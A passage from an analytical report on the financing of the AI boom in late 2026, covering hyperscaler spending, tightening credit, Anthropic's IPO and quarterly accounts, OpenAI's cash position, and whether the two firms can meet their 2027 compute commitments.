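Even hyperscalers with profitable businesses came under some pressure. On October 30 the rating agency S&P changed its outlook on Meta from stable to negative, a warning that it may lower the rating. According to *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street* (Ma, 2026), the agency was concerned about Meta's cash flow, spending and ability to make money from AI. Meta had just announced plans to sell $95 billion of new shares, and Alphabet had already announced an $85 billion share sale. These plans suggest that hyperscalers can still raise large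 sums, but increasingly from shareholders.

They can still sell bonds too. JPMorgan expects AI companies to sell $450 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026. It expects only $65 billion from leveraged finance, which is lending to riskier borrowers.

### A gap of nearly $1 trillion

Doubts about revenue were growing at the same time. In September, the Stanford economists Bernstein and Cummings found a gap of nearly $1 trillion between spending and AI revenue across Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX.

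Peck reports their conclusion that the companies would need to triple or quadruple their AI revenue in 2027 and every year after that for a decade. This can't be meant literally, because tripling every year for ten years would multiply revenue by 59,049, while Van Nieuwerburgh's revenue target for 2032 is only about 37 times what OpenAI and Anthropic earn now. The economists more likely mean that revenue must reach three or four times its current level in 2027 and stay at least that high for the rest of the decade.

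The $1 trillion gap is not a loss of that size, because much of the spending has had little time to earn anything, and the costs already include data centers due to open in 2027. But the gap also understates the problem, because companies have to pay for electricity and staff out of their AI revenue before they can recover the cost of the chips. Bernstein and Cummings also assume that financing costs will not rise much, which looks optimistic given October's bond yields.

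Goldman Sachs agrees that hyperscalers' AI revenue is too low to break even on their capex, but is more confident that they will eventually earn a return. Cummings also told Axios that he expected "trillions of dollars of profits" from AI, but too late to justify the current pace of investment. The disagreement is mainly about how long the profits will take, and whether investors will wait even though the chips lose their value after about five years.

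Slow adoption would make the wait longer. Ioannis Antonoglou, a co-founder of the startup Reflection AI, thinks businesses may need one or two decades to redesign their operations around AI. Mills adds that companies that adopt AI quickly are learning to cut costs, partly by switching to cheaper models that anyone can download and run. However, Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly 50 percent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third.

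Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, considers the worries overblown. In the iTiger article, she argues that the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are customers of the hyperscalers, shows that people will pay for AI. Her argument is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI, which spends more cash than it takes in. When OpenAI raises a dollar from investors and pays it to Oracle, Oracle can record a dollar of AI revenue that did not come from an AI user. The hyperscalers can rely on such revenue only while OpenAI can raise new funding.

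Some of the expected losses would be write-downs, which don't use cash but lower the recorded value of assets a company has already paid for. Gartner estimates that companies may have to write down more than $4 trillion of AI infrastructure by the end of 2032 if they keep investing at the current pace, according to Mills.

### Which way the link runs

If OpenAI or Anthropic could not pay, the hyperscalers would lose revenue and have less reason to build. A column on AI pricing in Advisor Perspectives (2026) described this worry in June. A price war between OpenAI and Anthropic seemed possible, and Amazon and Microsoft had spent heavily on capacity they expected to sell to the two firms.

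The effect on capex could be larger than the missed payments. OpenAI's contract with Oracle is worth an average of $60 billion a year, but the capacity costs about $185 billion to build. If the contract collapsed before construction began, each dollar of lost annual revenue would eliminate about three dollars of construction spending. The effect shrinks as Oracle completes the sites, because canceling them can't recover money it has already spent.

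Strong demand from other customers would also reduce the effect. In *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, Thoelcke (2026) reported in November that companies renting out AI chips had customers lined up for years, even as analysts trimmed their forecasts. Such a supplier could find another customer and keep building.

Wall Street's forecasts do not appear to assume that OpenAI and Anthropic will fail to pay. UBS expected capex growth to slow in 2027, but it also expected the two firms to provide 48 percent of Google Cloud's revenue that year. It published its capex forecast in July, two months before Van Nieuwerburgh presented his paper. If a cash shortfall in 2027 led hyperscalers to cut their plans, most of the cuts would probably come in 2028 or later.

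Trouble could also spread from lenders and hyperscalers to the two firms. IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure* predicts that a retreat in financing will hit frontier AI firms and neoclouds first. It notes that announcing a large financing plan is much easier than finding customers, guarantees and lenders for it. This would apply to Nvidia's plan, announced in August, to raise more than $500 billion of outside capital over time with Apollo, Blackstone and other investment firms.

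October's events fit this direction better, because lenders were already pulling back while the two firms' largest new bills were still months away. Ma reported at the end of the month that OpenAI had cut its fundraising target. The cut came as investors were becoming more selective, though it might also mean that OpenAI needed less money. If OpenAI raises less, it will have less to cover a shortfall in 2027.

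Slower data center construction could help the two firms. The Information suggested by July that the pressure on them to raise money might ease if growth in AI spending peaked. Late delivery would also reduce their compute bills for 2027, and delays are common. The data firm RegLayer counted at least 47 large data center projects that developers delayed or withdrew, or that authorities blocked, in 2026, and Bernstein considered only about 35 percent of the planned American pipeline credible, according to Parekh.

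But tighter credit in late 2026 would probably do little to reduce the 2027 bills, because data centers take years to build and developers raise the money in advance. JPMorgan expects much of the money that companies raise in 2027 to pay for projects in 2028. The sites that open in 2027 should mostly have their financing already, apart from struggling projects such as Nscale's. A credit squeeze could immediately make it harder for OpenAI to raise money, but most of the savings from slower construction would come a year or more later.

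The link Mint drew is therefore weak evidence for the prediction. Wall Street's slowdown, a 25 percent rise in capex to $1 trillion, could happen without changing OpenAI's receipts from customers or its bills for 2027, which determine the size of any shortfall. A credit squeeze changes how easily a firm can cover a shortfall, so October's events are more relevant to what would happen if the prediction came true.

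Some investors welcomed a slowdown. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) quotes a Wall Street veteran who called the new constraints "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". Advisor Perspectives expected shortages and other physical limits to slow the boom and make it last longer. A longer boom would give OpenAI's revenue more time to catch up with its commitments, but OpenAI would still have to pay for the capacity that arrives in 2027 unless its suppliers agreed to wait.

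## November and December 2026: new money and new accounts

Anthropic published its share prospectus on October 26, 2026, amended it three times in November, and began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. The amendments contain its third-quarter accounts and its most complete figures for what it owes and when it must pay. OpenAI has published nothing comparable, so outsiders still rely on leaks and press reports for information about its finances.

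### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it was almost $17 billion, an annualized run rate of $67.8 billion, or nearly 15 times the 2025 figure. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the results for the second and third quarters. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

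| 2026 | Revenue | Growth from previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | – | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | 144% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | 47% | −$0.6 billion |

Growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentages. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and by $5.4 billion in the third. In *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) considers the reason for this slowdown the biggest open question about the company's finances.

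Anthropic more likely reached a $65 billion run rate in August than in the second quarter, as Peck had it. Peck took the figure from an Axios report of August 17, and Anthropic had told investors only that it would pass $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026). A $65 billion run rate implies sales of $5.4 billion a month, and the third quarter averaged only $5.7 billion. Peck's date would therefore make the slowdown look much worse, while an August date would mean that sales kept growing through the summer.

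Anthropic blames its third-quarter operating loss mainly on two costs, one of which was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching program. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

The other was $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. At the third-quarter rate, this short-term computing costs $20 billion a year. Some of the capacity arriving in 2027 can replace it. If Anthropic lets some of the short-term contracts lapse, its total spending on computing will rise by less than the cost of the new capacity.

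### The $104 billion net loss

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, more than three times its revenue. AP attributes $94 billion of the loss to an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements. Most or all of that adjustment is the same revaluation of convertible notes that produced the first-half loss.

The operating loss for the nine months was only $1.3 billion, after deducting the $2.0 billion donation charge. At least $96 billion of the net loss was therefore non-cash. Some of the items that make up the remaining $9 billion or so may have used cash. The first-half accounts have a similar remainder of about $7.6 billion, but operating cash flow for that period was still positive, at $3.9 billion.

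That was a recent change. In June, PitchBook (2026) wrote that Anthropic had deployed $126.8 billion of capital without generating any cumulative free cash flow. One good half-year does not pay that back, but it means Anthropic was no longer using investors' money to run its business in early 2026.

### When Anthropic's bills fall due

In its November 10 amendment, Anthropic put its purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, up from $895.4 billion eight days earlier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports how much is due in each period, and the yearly averages below are calculated from those figures.

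| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The $70.7 billion is Anthropic's own total, well above the $45.8 billion that Cape Fear Advisors added up for the same 12 months. Those 12 months do not match the calendar year. If payments were spread evenly within each period, 2027 would include nine months at the first period's rate and three at the second's, for a total of about $82 billion. In practice, payments probably rise gradually, so this estimate could be off by several billion dollars.

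Anthropic's average bill from late 2027 to 2030 is about two-thirds higher than its bill for the next 12 months, so 2027 is not its hardest year. A prediction that its commitments will exceed its cash flow would be more plausible for 2028 or 2029, if growth has slowed by then.

The total has also grown quickly. Global Rift notes that a draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September listed at least $518 billion of computing commitments to six partners, and that Anthropic could not cancel about 80 percent of that amount. Part of the increase since then may come from counting more suppliers and leases, but some is new spending. Google's minimum, for example, rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first two public filings.

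Anthropic's customers have promised it far less. Kahn reports that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations at the end of June. This is the value of signed contracts for services Anthropic has yet to deliver, and it would cover less than two months of the $70.7 billion. Anthropic is offering business customers lower prices to move them to multi-year contracts with fixed minimums.

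### The share sale

On November 18, Anthropic raised $81.31 billion in the largest initial public offering (IPO) ever, selling about 980 million shares at $83 each. The previous record was SpaceX's $75 billion IPO in June. Anthropic had originally planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78. The final price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026), whose headline gives the amount raised in Singapore dollars.

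Existing shareholders planned to sell 23.6 million of the shares and keep the proceeds, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed the day before the sale. If they sold that many, they received about $2 billion and Anthropic received about $79 billion, before fees.

AiSeek's *Anthropic raises $81.3bn in IPO at $83 a share* (2026) explains that other reported totals are higher because they include additional sales. The banks that ran the sale had an option to buy another 123.75 million shares, which would raise $10.3 billion at the IPO price. Anthropic had also planned a separate $26 billion placement. If both went ahead and Anthropic received the money, it would have raised about $115 billion.

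On November 19, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The closing price was 17 percent above the IPO price but 13 percent below the opening price. Anthropic received no money from this trading, but a higher share price would let it raise the same sum later by selling a smaller stake.

Anthropic can also sell more shares without its founders losing control, because a special class of stock gives them 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, no matter how many ordinary shares exist. They are therefore less likely than most founders to resist another sale.

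### How long Anthropic's money would last

The $79 billion would cover between 11 and 12 months of Anthropic's estimated 2027 compute bill even if the company had no revenue. It is more useful to compare the money with the shortfall, which also depends on receipts and other costs.

The earlier estimate of $33 billion a year for Anthropic's costs other than computing included the non-cash donation charge. Without that charge, the estimate is about $25 billion, which is probably still too high because short-term computing was unusually expensive that quarter. The table combines these costs with an $82 billion compute bill and different amounts of revenue, on the assumption that customers pay promptly.

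| Revenue in 2027 | Result for 2027 | Months of shortfall that $79 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|
| $117 billion (80% above summer 2026) | $10 billion surplus | – |
| $90 billion (39% above summer 2026) | $17 billion shortfall | 56 |
| $68 billion (no growth after the third quarter) | $39 billion shortfall | 24 |

Anthropic also had its earlier savings, which Mowshowitz put at $131 billion based on accounts that ended on June 30. According to Williams, the only non-bank companies with larger cash reserves on that date were Google and Berkshire Hathaway. The savings and the IPO money together come to about $210 billion.

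If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $68 billion a year and its non-compute costs stayed at $25 billion, its shortfall would be $39 billion in 2027. The shortfall would then grow to about $74 billion a year, because the average annual compute bill rises to $117 billion. Anthropic's savings would run out in early 2030, but it would presumably cut staff, sublet capacity or renegotiate its contracts long before that.

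Anthropic could therefore pay its 2027 bills even if its growth stopped abruptly. It could still get into financial trouble by signing more contracts, and it may have to pay for some short-term computing that the table doesn't include. But for it to miss a payment in 2027, its revenue would have to collapse far more severely than in any of these scenarios.

### OpenAI's position, as far as press reports show it

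OpenAI's revenue tripled from a year earlier to $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, The Information reported. That was a third of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, though OpenAI has grown since. To reach the $36 billion it expected for the full year, OpenAI would need to average $10.1 billion a quarter for the rest of the year. Its annualized run rate in the summer was about $40 billion, or $10 billion a quarter, so the target looks realistic.

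Comparing revenue also requires care because Anthropic reports it on a gross basis, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). When a cloud company sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic counts everything the customer pays as revenue, including the cloud company's share. Its sales therefore look larger than they would under net reporting, which leaves that share out.

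OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. Bahure (2026), in *The economics of the AI boom*, puts the total equity OpenAI has raised at more than $170 billion, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. Nvidia did not make a proposed $100 billion investment, which its chief executive said in March was "not in the cards".

OpenAI reportedly had more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, after burning only $3.7 billion that quarter. Roughly $45 billion or more of its $122 billion funding round had therefore probably not yet arrived as cash. The investors may be paying in stages, only if OpenAI meets certain conditions, or partly in something other than cash, such as computing.

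Whether that money arrives before or during 2027 makes a large difference. OpenAI's March savings would fall to about $32 billion by the end of 2026 under its latest reported forecasts. The table compares OpenAI's forecast of its 2027 cash burn with the larger shortfall implied by Groundbreaker's August schedule, which leaves out staff and other costs.

| Shortfall in 2027 | Months covered by $32 billion | Months covered by $77 billion, if the rest arrives |
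|---|---|---|
| $40 billion (OpenAI's forecast) | 10 | 23 |
| $66 billion (August schedule, computing only) | 6 | 14 |

If the rest of the March money arrives, OpenAI could get through 2027 without a new funding round. The earlier estimates that it would run out of cash in the autumn, or in the first quarter, count only the money it already held or assume it raises nothing more. Whether the rest arrives is probably the largest uncertainty about OpenAI's position in 2027, and the company could settle it with a short disclosure.

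OpenAI will need more money after 2027. Global Rift reports that HSBC estimated a gap of about $207 billion between OpenAI's plans and the money it had secured. OpenAI itself expected negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 through 2030, and it does not expect a profit until 2029 or 2030. The known changes to its contracts in 2026 have mostly added to its commitments.

OpenAI has few alternatives to selling more shares. In November 2025, people close to the company said that it had little debt of its own and had not used a $4 billion credit line from several US banks, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025). The full credit line, if still available, would cover about five weeks of the forecast cash burn. OpenAI had not sold shares to the public by the time of Anthropic's IPO, which The Straits Times describes as the first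 by a major AI lab.

Other estimates of OpenAI's finances vary widely. Bahure, for example, cites a projected loss of about $14 billion for 2026, less than a third of the $45 billion that OpenAI reportedly expects to burn. Losses and cash burn can differ for good reasons, as they do in Anthropic's accounts, but without published accounts nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether such reasons explain this gap.

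### The case that growth will close the gap

Optimists first point out that past forecasts were too low. In the spring, Anthropic expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million. The actual figures were $11.6 billion and $974 million. Its annualized revenue rose from $4 billion in July 2025 to more than $9 billion in January 2026 and $47 billion in May. A year before the IPO, few people would have believed a forecast of $17 billion in quarterly revenue.

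Existing customers account for much of this growth. At the end of September, the customers Anthropic had a year earlier were paying about nine times as much as they had then, a net revenue retention of about 900 percent. Rijo reports that about 250 customers had each paid more than $10 million over the previous 12 months.

Optimists also argue that the firms are short of computing capacity, so new capacity will soon earn money. OpenAI told the Financial Times in November 2025 that a compute shortage was "the single biggest constraint" on it. Anthropic's third-quarter spending supports this, since it bought $5.0 billion of short-term capacity at high prices, which it would have had no reason to do if its machines were idle.

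New capacity can earn a lot if customers want it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its models to customers, who paid it $16.3 billion. It spent $9.7 billion on computing for research, Kahn reports. If money became tight, it could move some of that computing to paying customers, though its future models might suffer. Together, serving and research computing took 74 percent of revenue. Zinner's figure from the prospectus for all compute and infrastructure is only 55 percent, so the two counts probably don't cover the same costs.

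The growth Anthropic needs is modest by its recent standards. From October 2027 through 2030, its commitments average $117 billion a year. With other costs of $25 billion a year, it would need annual revenue of about $142 billion to pay for everything, a little more than twice the third-quarter rate. To reach that by spring 2029, the middle of the period, revenue would have to grow 31 percent a year. If other costs doubled, revenue would have to grow 39 percent a year, the same rate needed to reach Anthropic's reported 2029 projection.

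Williams gives a higher target, saying Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its spending. That seems right given that its investors expect a return on $1.5 trillion, but Anthropic needs less than that to pay the bills it has already committed to.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a December 2025 interview that the company tries to avoid excessive commitments by planning around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts. The rule is sensible, but it works only if the forecasts are good, and even then there is about a one-in-ten chance of doing worse than that scenario. Most of Anthropic's commitments came after the interview. The AI Corner's *A Single Foundation, Every Floor* counts roughly $517 billion in commitments that Anthropic signed over 11 months, and the total has grown since.

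The optimists' last argument is that investors will cover any remaining gap. Anthropic's IPO is good evidence for this. A month after lenders had pulled back from AI, investors bought 19 percent more shares than planned, at a price above the range. Ruwitch (2026), in *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*, noted that they bought despite volatile technology shares and growing concern about a bubble. Epoch AI had already found that lenders would finance a frontier AI firm's computing when suppliers shared the risk.

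### The case that share sales only postpone the test

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "we expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, treated the November 2 accounts as a sign that the decline had begun. Selling shares raises cash but does not change what customers pay, so if the slowdown continued, the IPO money would delay the shortfall until the larger bills of 2028 to 2030.

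Anthropic's revenue is also less secure than its growth suggests. Nearly a quarter of it came from two customers, according to the Reuters report cited by Global Rift. At the third-quarter rate, that is about $17 billion a year, so losing both would double the shortfall in the slower-growth case. Anthropic also warns that it may have to cut its prices. Muppidi reported in *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%* that the company had raised its sales forecast but delayed the date when it expected positive cash flow.

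How long a firm can cover a cash shortfall by selling shares depends on its share price. Anthropic raised $79 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion by selling about 5 percent of itself. At a quarter of that valuation, it would have had to sell 21 percent to raise the same amount. OpenAI is more exposed to a fall in its valuation because it still has to raise more of its money. To cover its forecast $40 billion cash burn for 2027, it would have to sell about 5 percent of itself at its March valuation, or 19 percent at a quarter of it.

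Valuations can fall for the same reasons that a firm needs money. *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex*, a paper on Chicago Booth's website, describes how a fall could spread. Investors treat long-term compute commitments almost like credit, because the expected payments raise the value of the companies that will receive them. Those companies can then borrow and build more. If investors come to doubt the commitments, valuations fall and the companies can borrow less, which slows the building that was supposed to produce future revenue.

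The IPO doesn't disprove this argument, because it took place while the first half of the process was still working. A share sale after a quarter in which revenue fell would be a better test, but no frontier AI firm has had to attempt one.

An OpenAI offering would also have to compete with other AI shares for investors' money. Rike and Buchanan report that SpaceX and Anthropic raised about $156 billion in their 2026 IPOs, and that Alphabet and Meta announced share sales of another $180 billion.

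The suppliers that have invested in the two firms also have less cash to spare. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion in the third quarter, its second negative quarter in a row, and Meta's was negative $2.1 billion. Amazon's was negative $42.4 billion over 12 months. Microsoft was the only one of the four largest spenders whose free cash flow remained comfortably positive, at $18.6 billion, partly because it could not build as fast as it had planned. Amazon or Google could still invest in a customer short of money, but they would probably have to borrow or sell shares first.

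Sceptics and optimists disagree less about 2027 than you might expect from the argument over a bubble. Global Rift places the industry's test in 2027 and 2028, when computing contracts, debt refinancing and the falling value of chips will all put pressure on it. Williams expects Anthropic to pay easily if growth continues and to struggle if demand for its products is close to saturation. Neither outcome depends on whether its cash flow in 2027 is slightly positive or slightly negative.

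### Van Nieuwerburgh's follow-up paper

On November 16, 2026, two days before Anthropic priced its shares, the National Bureau of Economic Research issued a second paper by Van Nieuwerburgh, this time with Zijin Su. *Clouds of Credit: Mapping the Financial Web Behind AI Compute* examines who owes what to whom. In September, Van Nieuwerburgh had said that the measurements needed to trace how losses would spread did not yet exist.

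Such a map is useful because some of Anthropic's suppliers also help finance it. Broadcom sells it chips, guarantees debt that paid for them and has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion. Google sells it computing, supports the leases on some of its data centers and owns part of the company. In its prospectus, Anthropic says that its non-voting shares belong mainly to "strategic business partners". If Anthropic stopped paying, such a partner could lose sales, have to honor a guarantee and see its stake in Anthropic lose value at the same time. Adding up each type of contract separately would not show that these losses could fall on the same company.

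Also on November 16, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave a speech on the risks that the AI buildout could pose to financial stability. Roach (2026) reports in *Meet Your Overlords* that Barr singled out the rapid growth of debt, complex financial obligations and circular financing, in which suppliers fund the customers who buy from them. The IPO makes Anthropic somewhat less dependent on such arrangements, because much of the new money came from outside investors. OpenAI still relies heavily on its suppliers, and the largest payments under its contracts are not yet due.
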